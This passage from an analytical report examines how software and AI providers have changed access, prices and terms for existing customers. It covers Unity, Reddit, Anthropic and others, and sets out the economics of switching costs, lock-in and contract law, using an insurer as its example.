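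Unity had promised in 2019 that studios that stayed on an existing version of its software could keep that version's terms. It removed that promise from its terms in April 2023, five months before it announced the fee. Few customers would have thought the deletion mattered much at the time.

Studios protested, and several mobile-game companies, including Voodoo and Azur, switched off Unity's advertising service in their games, which immediately reduced Unity's revenue. Unity apologised ten days after the announcement. It exempted its cheapest plan and existing games that stayed on current versions, and let studios pay 2.5% of revenue if that was less than the fee. In September 2024 it cancelled the fee for games and said it would instead raise the price of its Pro plan by 8% and its Enterprise plan by 25%. Studios had been more willing to accept a higher price than a fee they couldn't predict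 or avoid.

Twitter gave less warning and made fewer concessions. On 2 February 2023 it announced that free use of its API would end on 9 February. Its owner, Elon Musk, blamed scammers and manipulators who used the API to run bots. Twitter missed the deadline and didn't publish full prices until the end of March, when it gave users of the old plans about 30 days to move. The cheapest plan that let users read many posts cost $100 a month, and *Wired* reported that plans for large users started at $42,000 a month. Academics who had collected millions of posts for free lost access to the data their projects depended on. After some public services stopped posting automated weather warnings and transport alerts, Twitter restored free access for such services, but not for researchers.

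Reddit, a network of discussion forums, announced in April 2023 that it would charge for its API but did not say how much. Christian Selig, who made a popular app for reading Reddit called Apollo, learned the price on 31 May, a month before it took effect. Reddit wanted $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo made about seven billion requests a month, so Selig would have owed about $20 million a year. He closed the app at the end of June. Moderators closed more than 8,000 forums to the public for two days or more in protest. Reddit kept the price. It exempted non-commercial apps for people with disabilities and tools used by the unpaid moderators it relied on.

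Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said in April that Reddit did not want to give its data for free to "some of the largest companies in the world", meaning those that trained AI models on it. Meta used almost the same words about WhatsApp three years later. The app makers could not pay for Reddit's data, but the large companies could, and Google soon signed a licensing deal.

In March 2023 the video-call company Zoom changed its terms to give itself broad rights over customers' content, including for machine learning. Few people noticed until 6 August, when the website *Stack Diary* published the clause and customers began to ask whether Zoom was training AI on their meetings. Zoom said the next day that it would not do so without consent, and by 11 August it had rewritten the terms to rule out training on customers' audio, video and chats. There is no evidence that it had trained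 on meetings without permission. Zoom lost little by dropping a right that it said it was not using, which helps to explain why it changed the terms in under a week.

### AI companies choosing their customers

Windsurf made a programming tool that let developers use models from several companies, and many chose Anthropic's Claude. In early June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

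Anthropic's promise to give notice before retiring a model did not help Windsurf, because Anthropic was not retiring the models and kept selling them to others. An insurer whose developers used Windsurf would also have lost part of that tool, despite having no dispute or contract with Anthropic. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, and in mid-July another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that Claude was fully available again. Access had been restricted for about six weeks.

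Two weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic told *Wired* that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing products. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China. On 5 September 2025 it extended the restriction, effective immediately, to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries, wherever the customer operated. Anthropic gave security reasons, including the risk that a government could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. In November, Trae, a programming tool that ByteDance offers outside China, stopped providing Claude.

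Under such a rule, an insurer could lose access without changing how it uses the model. If a Chinese group bought 51% of the insurer's shares, its staff would no longer be eligible to send claims to the model, and its technical team might be the last to hear about the sale.

OpenAI has also enforced limits by region. In late June 2024 it emailed developers in China and other unsupported regions that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Its terms had never permitted use from China, but it had tolerated much of it. Within days, Chinese AI companies offered the affected developers discounts and help switching to their services.

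Restrictions on other companies' tools have affected individual subscribers most. Anthropic's monthly plans include Claude Code, and a subscriber who runs software all day can use computing worth far more than the plan's price. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside programs that signed in through these plans while imitating Claude Code. In April, with about a day's notice, it ended the plans' coverage of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools. Subscribers could still use Claude in those tools by paying for what they used, and Anthropic offered them a one-off credit. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had not designed its subscriptions for such heavy use. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying the tool's features before locking it out.

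In February, Google had similarly cut off subscribers who ran OpenClaw through its coding product, Antigravity, some of them without warning. Mohan, who had moved from Windsurf to Google, said the extra traffic had badly degraded the service for everyone else. He promised that people who had not known they were breaking the rules would be able to regain access.

Prices for existing models have moved in both directions. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%. A week later Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it moved the model from preview to general release. It also merged two output prices into one, so a deployer that didn't use the model's reasoning mode paid $2.50 per million output tokens instead of $0.60. Google kept the old rates on an earlier preview version for four more weeks. The insurer could also pay more even if listed prices stayed the same.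 For example, Google rerouted requests for older Gemini models to newer ones and charged the newer models' rates.

### When a government makes the decision

Nayara Energy, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns a 49% stake, runs a large oil refinery in India. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and staff lost access to their email and stored company documents. Nayara said it had received no notice. It went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

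Nayara was a paying customer of an American company and was based in a country that had not sanctioned it. Its location was therefore a poor guide to its risk, which came from a shareholder and from a third jurisdiction where its supplier did business. Having local lawyers and a court that would hear the case quickly may have helped, but Microsoft did not publicly explain why it reversed its decision.

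Users can also lose access to a service because of a regulator's complaint against its provider. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about the legal basis for training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. Italian users could not speed this up because only OpenAI could meet the authority's conditions.

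### Telling the motives apart

The companies involved usually gave an acceptable reason for these changes, and often more than one. A deployer can test a stated reason by looking at which customers the change affects and when it ends. If a supplier is short of capacity, it should restrict heavy users whether or not they compete with it, and relax the limits when it gets more chips. If it wants to weaken a competitor, it will single out that competitor and leave equally heavy users alone. A safety rule should apply even to customers who offer to pay more. A restriction required by law should match the scope of that law and end when the legal order does.

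By this test, Meta's main motive was competition. It excluded assistants based on their purpose rather than their message volume, and it sold the same access despite its technical objections. Anthropic's motive for restricting Windsurf is less clear. Windsurf users could still connect to Claude with their own Anthropic keys, which would have used the same chips, so a shortage cannot fully explain the restriction. But fewer people would have done so, and Anthropic was turning away demand at the time. The OpenClaw restriction seems to have been mostly about capacity and price, since Anthropic let the same people run the same tool once they paid by use. Steinberger's suspicion is still reasonable, because raising the price of outside tools also helps Anthropic's own.

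The ownership rule fits a safety or security motive better than the others do, because Anthropic gave up paying customers, many of whom were no threat to its business. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping Chinese AI companies from learning from Claude's answers, and that interest would lead to the same rule.

The distinction matters to an insurer because each motive has a different early sign. An insurer doesn't compete with Anthropic, but its software suppliers may, or may be about to join a company that does. The insurer can watch for news of a merger, usage limits that suggest a shortage, or sanctions that name one of its shareholders. The table compares the main cases, all of which affected existing customers as well as new ones.

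| Change | Warning | Who lost most | What followed | Likely main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta bans rival assistants from WhatsApp, 2025 | Three months; none for newcomers | Makers of AI assistants | Fee, then free access in Europe by order | Competition |
| Meta charges all businesses for WhatsApp replies, 2026 | Three months | Businesses that answer customers there | Charge in force | Revenue |
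| Unity's fee per install, 2023 | Sixteen weeks | Makers of free games | Softened in ten days, cancelled in a year | Revenue |
| Twitter ends free API, 2023 | One week, later extended | Researchers, small developers | Kept; public services exempted | Revenue |
| Reddit's API price, 2023 | One month after the price was known | Makers of outside apps | Kept; accessibility and moderation exempted | Revenue |
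| Zoom's data clause, 2023 | Hardly anyone noticed it | No proven loss | Rewritten within a week of publicity | Room for AI features |
| OpenAI blocks traffic from China, 2024 | About two weeks | Developers in China | Users moved to Chinese models | Not fully explained |
| Anthropic limits Windsurf, 2025 | Under five days | Windsurf and its users | Restored under a new owner | Competition and capacity |
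| Google reprices Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Four weeks on one older version | Deployers not using reasoning | New price kept | Revenue |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | None | Chinese-owned companies abroad | Trae dropped Claude | Security |
| Anthropic's plans stop covering OpenClaw, 2026 | About a day | Heavy subscribers | One-off credit, then payment by use | Capacity |
| Microsoft suspends Nayara, 2025 | None | Nayara | Restored in about a week | Sanctions |
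| OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Almost none | Italian users | Restored after four weeks | Regulator's order |

### Warning time and reversal

Most of the companies that changed a price gave about a month's notice or more. Those that decided a customer no longer qualified usually gave two weeks or less, and Meta, which gave three months, was the exception. The difference makes some sense, because a company that wants to keep its customers has to give them time to adjust their budgets. It has little reason to wait when it wants to lose a customer, and under sanctions it isn't allowed to. A deployer that plans only around the 60 days' notice it gets before a model retires has therefore not planned for losing its eligibility at shorter notice.

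Advance notice can also be less useful than it appears. Developers of Reddit apps knew for six weeks that a charge was coming, but could not tell whether they would survive it until they saw the price. Unity's customers had sixteen weeks, which gave them plenty of time to change their budgets but far too little to rebuild a game.

Companies retreated furthest when customers could take their business elsewhere, even if other customers had protested more loudly. Reddit's users closed thousands of forums but won only exemptions, because the app makers had no equivalent platform to move to. Unity's customers could build their next games with a competitor's software and could cut Unity's advertising income that same week. Zoom's customers could switch to several similar products, and Zoom lost almost nothing by agreeing with them. Where customers lacked this leverage, access returned because an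 authority ordered it, as in Europe, or because the supplier's objection disappeared, as when Windsurf changed owners.

An insurer with one ordinary account has little of either kind of leverage by itself. It benefits when larger customers object to the same change, as it would have when banks persuaded Anthropic to revise its data-retention rule. It gets much less help with a decision that affects only its own account, because other customers have no reason to object.

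### Why famous cases give no frequency

These thirteen cases do not show how likely a provider is to do something like this in a given year. They are famous because something went badly wrong, and nobody compiles a comparable list of suppliers that kept their terms unchanged or raised prices by 3% without complaint. Dividing the number of cases by the number of years would only measure how often such disputes reach the news.

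The list also exaggerates how often suppliers reverse their changes. Suppose that 100 suppliers each make a harsh change and 20 of them reverse it. Reversals make good stories, so assume that journalists cover 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 changes that stay in force. A reader of the news would then know of 24 cases, two-thirds of them reversals, although only one-fifth of the suppliers reversed their changes.

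Some other errors lead to undercounting. Windsurf's loss of access became public because its chief executive posted about it, but many companies in that position would keep quiet in the hope of getting their access back. Large customers may also persuade a supplier to drop a change before the supplier announces it, in which case neither the change nor its reversal is counted.

To reliably estimate how often suppliers make harmful changes, researchers would need to choose the suppliers before looking at what they had done. They would then check archived copies of each supplier's terms, price pages and changelogs over a fixed period and count every change that met a written definition of harm, including unremarkable ones. The count would still miss cut-offs that affect a single customer, because suppliers do not publish them.

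## Why switching costs give the provider power over its customers

Unity's customers could threaten to leave, unlike the makers of Reddit apps. To know which group it resembles, a deployer has to estimate its switching cost, which is everything it would spend or lose by moving to another supplier. If leaving would cost an insurer €400,000, its provider can impose changes that cost the insurer slightly less than that and still keep it as a customer.

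### What it costs to leave

Changing the model itself can be trivial. On the gateway OpenRouter, a customer switches by editing one string in its software (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). The insurer's switching costs come from everything it has built around the model.

Each time the model misread a claim, the insurer added a sentence to the prompt. After a year, the prompt is largely a list of corrections for one model's mistakes. Another model may need different corrections, or follow the old ones too literally. The insurer can reuse its test set of old claims, because the right outcome of a claim doesn't depend on who made the model. But it has to rerun the tests, review every decision that changed, and fix any software that depends on the old answer format.

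If the insurer has fine-tuned a model, it owns the settled claims it used for training, but the tuned model usually stays on the provider's servers. After switching, the insurer would have to pay for the training again, if the new provider offers fine-tuning at all. Stored histories are easier to move as text than to keep usable. For example, a numerical search index built with one company's model doesn't work with another company's model, so the insurer may have to process its whole archive again.

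Agents add more work, because the insurer has to describe its tools and set permissions for each one. Wang and colleagues could tell 36 model versions apart from their tool choices alone, so a replacement will probably use the same tools differently. The insurer would need to check for differences before letting a new agent issue payments.

Some of the costs have little to do with engineering. Before the insurer can send claims to a new provider, its lawyers and security staff have to approve the provider's data terms, its subcontractors and the countries where it processes data. Claims handlers also have to relearn when to distrust the model. A handler who knows that the current model flags too many handwritten invoices as suspicious may take months to notice that its successor flags too few.

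Finally, the insurer may have promised to spend a minimum amount. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in exchange for fixed minimum spending. An insurer that switches providers halfway through such a contract has to pay both until the contract ends.

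The insurer's switching cost includes only what it could avoid by staying, so the year it already spent writing prompts doesn't count. The switching cost generally grows as the insurer connects the model to more of its systems, but it drops when the provider retires a model, because the insurer then has to retest its prompts and claims even if it stays. That makes retirement a good time to compare competitors.

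### Low prices first, high prices later

*The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) models two firms that sell to the same customers in two periods, with switching costs in the second. In a simpler version with identical providers, serving the insurer costs any provider 10 in each period, and switching providers between the periods costs the insurer 4.

It is easiest to start with the second period. Rival providers compete with each other until they offer the service at cost, which is 10. If the insurer leaves, it pays 10 for the service and 4 to switch. Its current provider can therefore charge up to:

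p₂ = c + s = 10 + 4 = 14

Here c is the cost of serving the insurer and s is the switching cost. In the first period, the insurer is still free to choose. Every provider knows that winning it now will bring a profit of 4 later, so each is willing to lose up to that amount to get it. They keep undercutting each other until the expected profit over both periods is zero:

(p₁ − c) + δ(p₂ − c) = 0, so p₁ = c − δs

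δ is how much a provider values money in the second period compared with money now. If it doesn't discount the future at all, δ is 1 and the first price is 6. If δ is 0.9, the first price is 6.4.

Ignoring the time value of money, the insurer pays 6 and then 14, or 20 in total, the same as if switching had been free and the price had been 10 both times. The initial discount offsets the higher second price. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, conclude that such competition for customers, through introductory offers and price wars, can adequately replace ordinary competition and is sometimes fiercer.

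A longer relationship makes the provider's power look smaller still. If there is a third period, a rival that wins the insurer in the second period can expect to earn 4 from it in the third, so the rival will offer a second-period price of 6. Leaving would then cost the insurer 6 + 4 = 10, so its current provider can't charge more than 10 in that period. The prices over the three periods become 6, 10 and 14, and the provider collects the switching cost once rather than in every period after the first.

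In Klemperer's own model, where the two firms' products differ, customers may pay more in both periods than they would without switching costs. Customers realise that a firm with a large market share will charge more later, so a low first-period price attracts fewer of them, and firms have less reason to offer one.

### Where the comfort fails

The insurer gets a discount only for the profits that providers expected when they competed for its business. Suppose everyone expected a switching cost of 4, but the insurer then connected the model to its payment system and the cost grew to 9. The provider can now charge 19, and the insurer pays 25 in total. The same happens if a chip shortage or a new owner gives the provider an unforeseen reason to raise prices.

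Buyers can also overestimate how readily they will switch. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) models consumers who expect to switch promptly whenever it becomes worthwhile, and so make little effort to start with the best offer. Providers then face weak competition at the start as well as later. Companies have purchasing departments and may do better, but a manager who says "we can always change models later" makes the same mistake if the company never does.

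Unlike a price rise, a change to data terms or quality can cost the insurer more than the provider gains. When a provider raises the price by 4, it gains exactly what the insurer loses, and competition can return that gain through a lower first price. Suppose instead that the contract fixes the second price at 10, and the provider starts keeping claims for longer. This might cost the insurer 4 in legal work and added risk but be worth only 1 to the provider. Competition would then lower the first price by at most 1, to 9, and the insurer's total cost would be 9 + 10 + 4 = 23.

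The harm could be greater if the insurer doesn't notice the change. The switching cost limits how far the provider can raise its price, because the insurer compares its bill with the cost of leaving. It can't make that comparison for a slow decline in accuracy or a use of its data that it doesn't know about, so it might stay even if leaving were free.

The average customer can also break even while some customers lose badly. Suppose half of a provider's customers have a switching cost of 1 and half have a switching cost of 7, and the provider has to charge everyone the same because it can't tell them apart. At a second price of 11, it would keep them all and earn 1 from each. At 17, it keeps only those with the higher switching cost but earns 7 from each, or 3.5 per original customer, so it charges 17. Competition lowers the first price by 3.5, to 6.5. A customer that built little around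 the model pays 6.5, then leaves and pays 11, including the switching cost, for a total of 17.5. A customer that built a lot pays 6.5 and then 17, for a total of 23.5.

| Case | First price | Later cost to the customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Switching cost of 4, which everyone foresees | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Switching cost grows to 9 unexpectedly | 6 | 19 | 25 |
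| Price stays fixed, but new data terms cost the customer 4 and earn the provider 1 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Mixed customers: switching cost of 1 | 6.5 | 11 | 17.5 |
| Mixed customers: switching cost of 7 | 6.5 | 17 | 23.5 |

An insurer that uses payment agents, has a fine-tuned model and has spent a year getting approvals is like the customer in the last row. It gets the same introductory offer as a shop that uses the model to write product descriptions.

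### Hold-up

These examples assume that the insurer invests, but fear of the later price can stop it from doing so. Economists call it hold-up when one party demands better terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. The economist Oliver Williamson made hold-up central to his explanation of why companies sometimes own their suppliers instead of buying from them. A buyer that could choose among many suppliers before investing depends on one afterwards, a change Williamson called the "fundamental transformation".

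Suppose the insurer could spend 6 to connect its payment system to one provider's agent. The connection would save it 10, for a net gain of 4, but would be useless with any other provider. Once the insurer has spent the 6, the provider can ask for half of the saving. The insurer would agree, since keeping 5 is better than keeping nothing, and would end up with a loss of 1. If it expects this, it won't build the connection, and the two companies together lose the gain of 4. The provider therefore has its own reason to want a binding promise that it won't ask for a share later.

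A contract could solve the problem if it covered everything that might happen. The insurer's contract can fix a price per token, but a new model might use twice as many tokens to reach the same answer. The provider can promise to keep the weights constant and still change the router and the classifiers. Nobody could have written a clause in 2024 about a safety risk that the provider discovered in 2026. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that what matters then is who may decide whatever the contract leaves open, and that this right normally belongs to the asset's owner. The provider owns the weights and controls the servers, so it makes most of those decisions.

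Hold-up can happen without a threat or bad faith. A provider whose costs have risen may raise prices for all its customers at renewal, and the insurer will pay more than it would have agreed to before it built the connection.

### What restrains a provider

A provider that exploits its current customers also warns the customers it hopes to win. The warning is most effective when the mistreatment is public, as Anthropic's retention rule was. It is less effective when an insurer gets a smaller discount at renewal than it would have received as a new customer, because other buyers never hear about it.

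A provider has more reason not to exploit locked-in customers while its market is growing. Suppose it could charge 100 locked-in customers 4 more each, for a gain of 400, but would have to charge newcomers the same price. If the increase drove away 300 newcomers, each worth 2 to the provider over time, it would lose 600, so it would do better to leave the price alone. Once the market has matured and only 100 newcomers are at stake, the loss is 200 and the increase is profitable. A provider can avoid this tradeoff by offering newcomers credits or negotiating prices individually, since it can then charge old customers more without putting off new ones.

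Anthropic's figures suggest that existing customers matter more to its growth than this example implies. It reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending, on average, about nine times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This gives Anthropic good reason to keep its customers happy, because most of them still have more work to give it, but those customers are probably also finding it harder to switch providers.

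Some deployers use several providers at once, which economists call multi-homing. This gives a deployer an alternative only if both models can do the same job. An insurer that sorts claims with Claude and drafts letters with Gemini already has approvals for both and some staff experience with each, which would help if it had to move. But it still couldn't sort claims the day after losing Claude, and it now depends on two companies.

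Close substitutes restrain a provider's prices. The limit on what it can charge is the price of the best alternative, plus the cost of switching to it, plus whatever the provider's better quality is worth to the customer. If the alternative costs 10, switching to it costs 4 and the quality difference is worth 2, the limit is 16. If the alternative catches up in quality, the limit falls to 14, even if the customer never considers leaving.

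### How API customers have behaved

OpenRouter's public sales data are the best evidence of how customers switch. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly figures for 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 and followed the 62 "frontier" versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they appeared. The median frontier version had lost half of its share of revenue twelve weeks after its launch period and kept only about 4% a year later. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Most of the loss came from individual applications shifting their spending from one model to another.

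These figures may overstate how readily customers switch, because they measure shares of a market that grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before, so many customers may have kept existing work on the old model and given new work to a newer one. A provider's power is still limited if it has to compete for each new project, but the figures are weaker evidence that customers can easily move a system that already works.

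How quickly customers moved also depended on the task. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't decline at all in translation. Slow movement doesn't necessarily mean customers are locked in, since a customer whose translations are already good enough has little to gain from a better model.

The insurer would probably move more slowly than any of these customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, and its data does not include large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have validated a model within their own systems to take longer, though they did not measure this.

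*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study, found more loyalty in OpenRouter's data from the first months of 2025, around the release of three models. Customers adopted each one within weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not from competing companies' models. It also stayed popular at $3 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark, 72.9% to 60.4%. Fradkin could not tell whether customers valued some quality that the benchmark missed or whether branding and integration with coding tools kept them from switching. Data on three releases over a few months also can't show where customers eventually went, which may be why Zhang and colleagues attribute much more of the movement to rivals.

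Fradkin also found multi-homing in all four of the popular applications he examined, two for programming and two for chat. The programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, mostly ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro second. But these tools let each user choose a model, so the mix partly reflects users' different tastes and doesn't show that a company with one automated process keeps a second model ready for it.

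*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. The study interprets this as pricing power for the leading companies. But it compares different models, and better models tend to cost more, so this weak relationship doesn't show how customers would respond if one model's price rose. Some customers of open-weight models are also slow to switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests to hosted open-weight models in late 2025, found that older versions remained in use after newer ones came out. The five largest model families received 87% of the demand.

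Providers in this market have rarely raised a model's list price after customers adopted it, contrary to one part of the two-period model. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of proprietary versions changed in only 4.8% of the months they observed. Google's repricing of Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. Negotiated prices might have followed a different pattern, since list prices don't show whether customers' discounts shrank at renewal.

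Lock-in can hurt a customer even if its provider never raises the price. New models reduced the price of a given level of quality by about 70% a year, while the prices of existing versions did not fall. A level of quality that cost 10 last year therefore costs a new customer about 3. An existing customer with a switching cost of 4 would move, because 3 + 4 is less than 10, but one with a switching cost of 8 would stay and pay more than three times the going rate.

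### How far behind the open-weight models are

An insurer that moved to an open-weight model on its own machines would escape most of its provider's powers but lose some quality. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) estimated this loss as a delay in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then looked for the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score.

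The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the leading open-weight model was about three months behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

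An insurer that pins a model for a year spends most of that year further behind the newest model than Kimi, which is three months behind. Better general ability is therefore unlikely to be the reason the insurer stays with its provider, although benchmark scores don't measure how well Kimi would sort its insurance claims.

Security approval may be harder to get. If the insurer's reviewers refuse to accept a Chinese model, the best American one is Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind. The insurer would also have to buy expensive hardware or pay a hosting company. Renting Kimi isn't especially cheap either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

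Some customers already consider open models good enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told *Axios* in June that some open models "are as good without the price tag", and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". But many people still pay for the most capable model because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. Open models are therefore a stronger alternative for established tasks, such as sorting claims, than for products that depend on the newest abilities.

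### The provider's own bills

Switching costs determine how much a provider could take from its customers, and the provider's finances give some idea of how tempted it may be to do so. Anthropic published unusually detailed financial figures in a securities filing on 2 November 2026, before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the change mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which cost much more than computing under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches donations.

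Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Customers have made much smaller promises in return. In October, Kahn reported that many could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that as of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. In one sense, then, Anthropic has invested first and depends on its customers staying. But the chips that serve one insurer can serve another, so a single customer has little bargaining power. Of the more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, only about 250 spend more than $10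 million. An insurer outside those 250 could leave without Anthropic's managers hearing about it.

Under this pressure, Anthropic could raise prices for customers who can't easily leave, or spend less on serving them. But high costs alone don't allow a company with strong competitors to raise prices, and Anthropic could instead lower them to win more business. So far, this is closer to what has happened. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's estimate that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters.

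Anthropic also does not need the money immediately. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It also expects to replace its short-term computing with cheaper capacity of its own, which would ease the cost pressure behind its third-quarter loss.

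Anthropic's legal structure may give it some freedom to resist shareholders who want higher profits. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the company's directors. An insurer still can't predict from this what it will pay next year, since a company can pursue a public purpose while charging its business customers more.

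Investors nevertheless want it to be hard for customers to leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said that Anthropic needs to "create switching costs" by becoming part of how its customers work. This is an outsider's advice rather than Anthropic's stated plan, but the multi-year contracts with minimum spending would also make leaving harder.

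Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that pressure from public investors will change how Anthropic behaves, and advises customers to resist long contracts. In the two-period model, however, a long contract can be worth signing if it binds the provider too. A contract that fixed the price at 10 for both periods would protect the insurer from a later price of 14. If the contract fixes only the insurer's minimum spending, the insurer should ask whether the discount is large enough to compensate for the higher switching cost.

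## What contract and consumer law say about one-sided changes

When a provider changes its terms halfway through a contract, the insurer's lawyers will almost always find a clause that allowed it. The large providers' standard contracts let them change the terms, the service and the price. The legal argument is therefore usually about how the provider used that power, for instance whether it gave proper notice or applied new rules to data it already held.

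### What the standard contracts allow

Providers revise their contracts often, and large customers negotiate their own. The table uses OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, and the customer agreements of Google Cloud and AWS as they stood in 2025. AWS resells Claude and other companies' models through Bedrock. The retirement periods for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their published deprecation policies.

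| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers the change material; otherwise on posting | 30 days after posting or notice | 30 days after posting if material | On posting; 90 days' notice for worse service-level agreements |
| Retiring a service | Six months for generally available models | 60 days for public models | 12 months for listed services, unless a similar one replaces them | 12 months for important functions, with exceptions for security, law and cost |
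| Suspending a customer | Breach, legal duty, or a risk of harm or liability | Breach, attack, legal bar, or a material increase in Anthropic's costs | Uncorrected breach after 24 hours; at once in an emergency | Breach, security risk, possible liability or late payment |
| Training on business data | Only if the customer agrees | No | Only with permission | No |

Thirty days' notice protects the insurer less than it seems to if the period starts when the provider posts a new document on its website. The insurer's software calls the model thousands of times a day without anyone opening that page. OpenAI also decides whether a change is important enough to need advance notice. AWS can change most of its agreement by posting a new version, although it gives 30 days' notice before raising a fee.

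Besides misconduct, Anthropic's suspension clause covers cases where serving the customer would materially increase Anthropic's costs or where a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses during a suspension. Anthropic and AWS may also end the whole contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice, which is half the notice Anthropic gives before it retires a model.

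The terms for a model can depend on where the customer buys it. Google sells Gemini through its cloud business and through a separate service for developers. Under the developer service's 2025 terms, Google could use what people sent through the free version to improve its products, but not what they sent through the paid one. A developer who tested prompts on that service with real claims would have bypassed the insurer's contract, just as they would have with a personal Claude account.

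Promises about data are the firmest part of these contracts. Google, for example, has agreed not to amend its data-processing agreement in ways that materially weaken security or widen its use of customers' personal data. None of the four companies limits its power to change model behaviour in a comparable way. Some of the most important rules are in separate documents, such as usage policies and lists of supported countries, which the provider can edit without amending the main contract.

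### Notice and assent in American law

Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America later took over the business and posted a new contract on its website that added charges, sent disputes to arbitration and banned class actions. Douglas paid automatically by credit card and had no reason to visit the site. He used the service for four years before he found out about the charges and sued.

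In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to send a customer to arbitration. The judges reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, which a customer cannot accept without knowing about it. Continuing to use a service may count as acceptance, but only after proper notice. Customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changed terms.

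An insurer whose software sends claims automatically is in much the same position as Douglas, except that it has probably signed a contract that allows changes by posting. Online shoppers at the supermarket chain Safeway had also agreed in advance to check for new terms, but a federal court in California held in 2014 that this did not bind them to changes they had never heard about. Safeway had to pay more than $30 million for charging higher prices online than its original terms allowed. But a judge is more likely to expect a company with a legal department to read its supplier's notices than a shopper to read a supermarket's, and an email to the address on the account would probably be enough notice.

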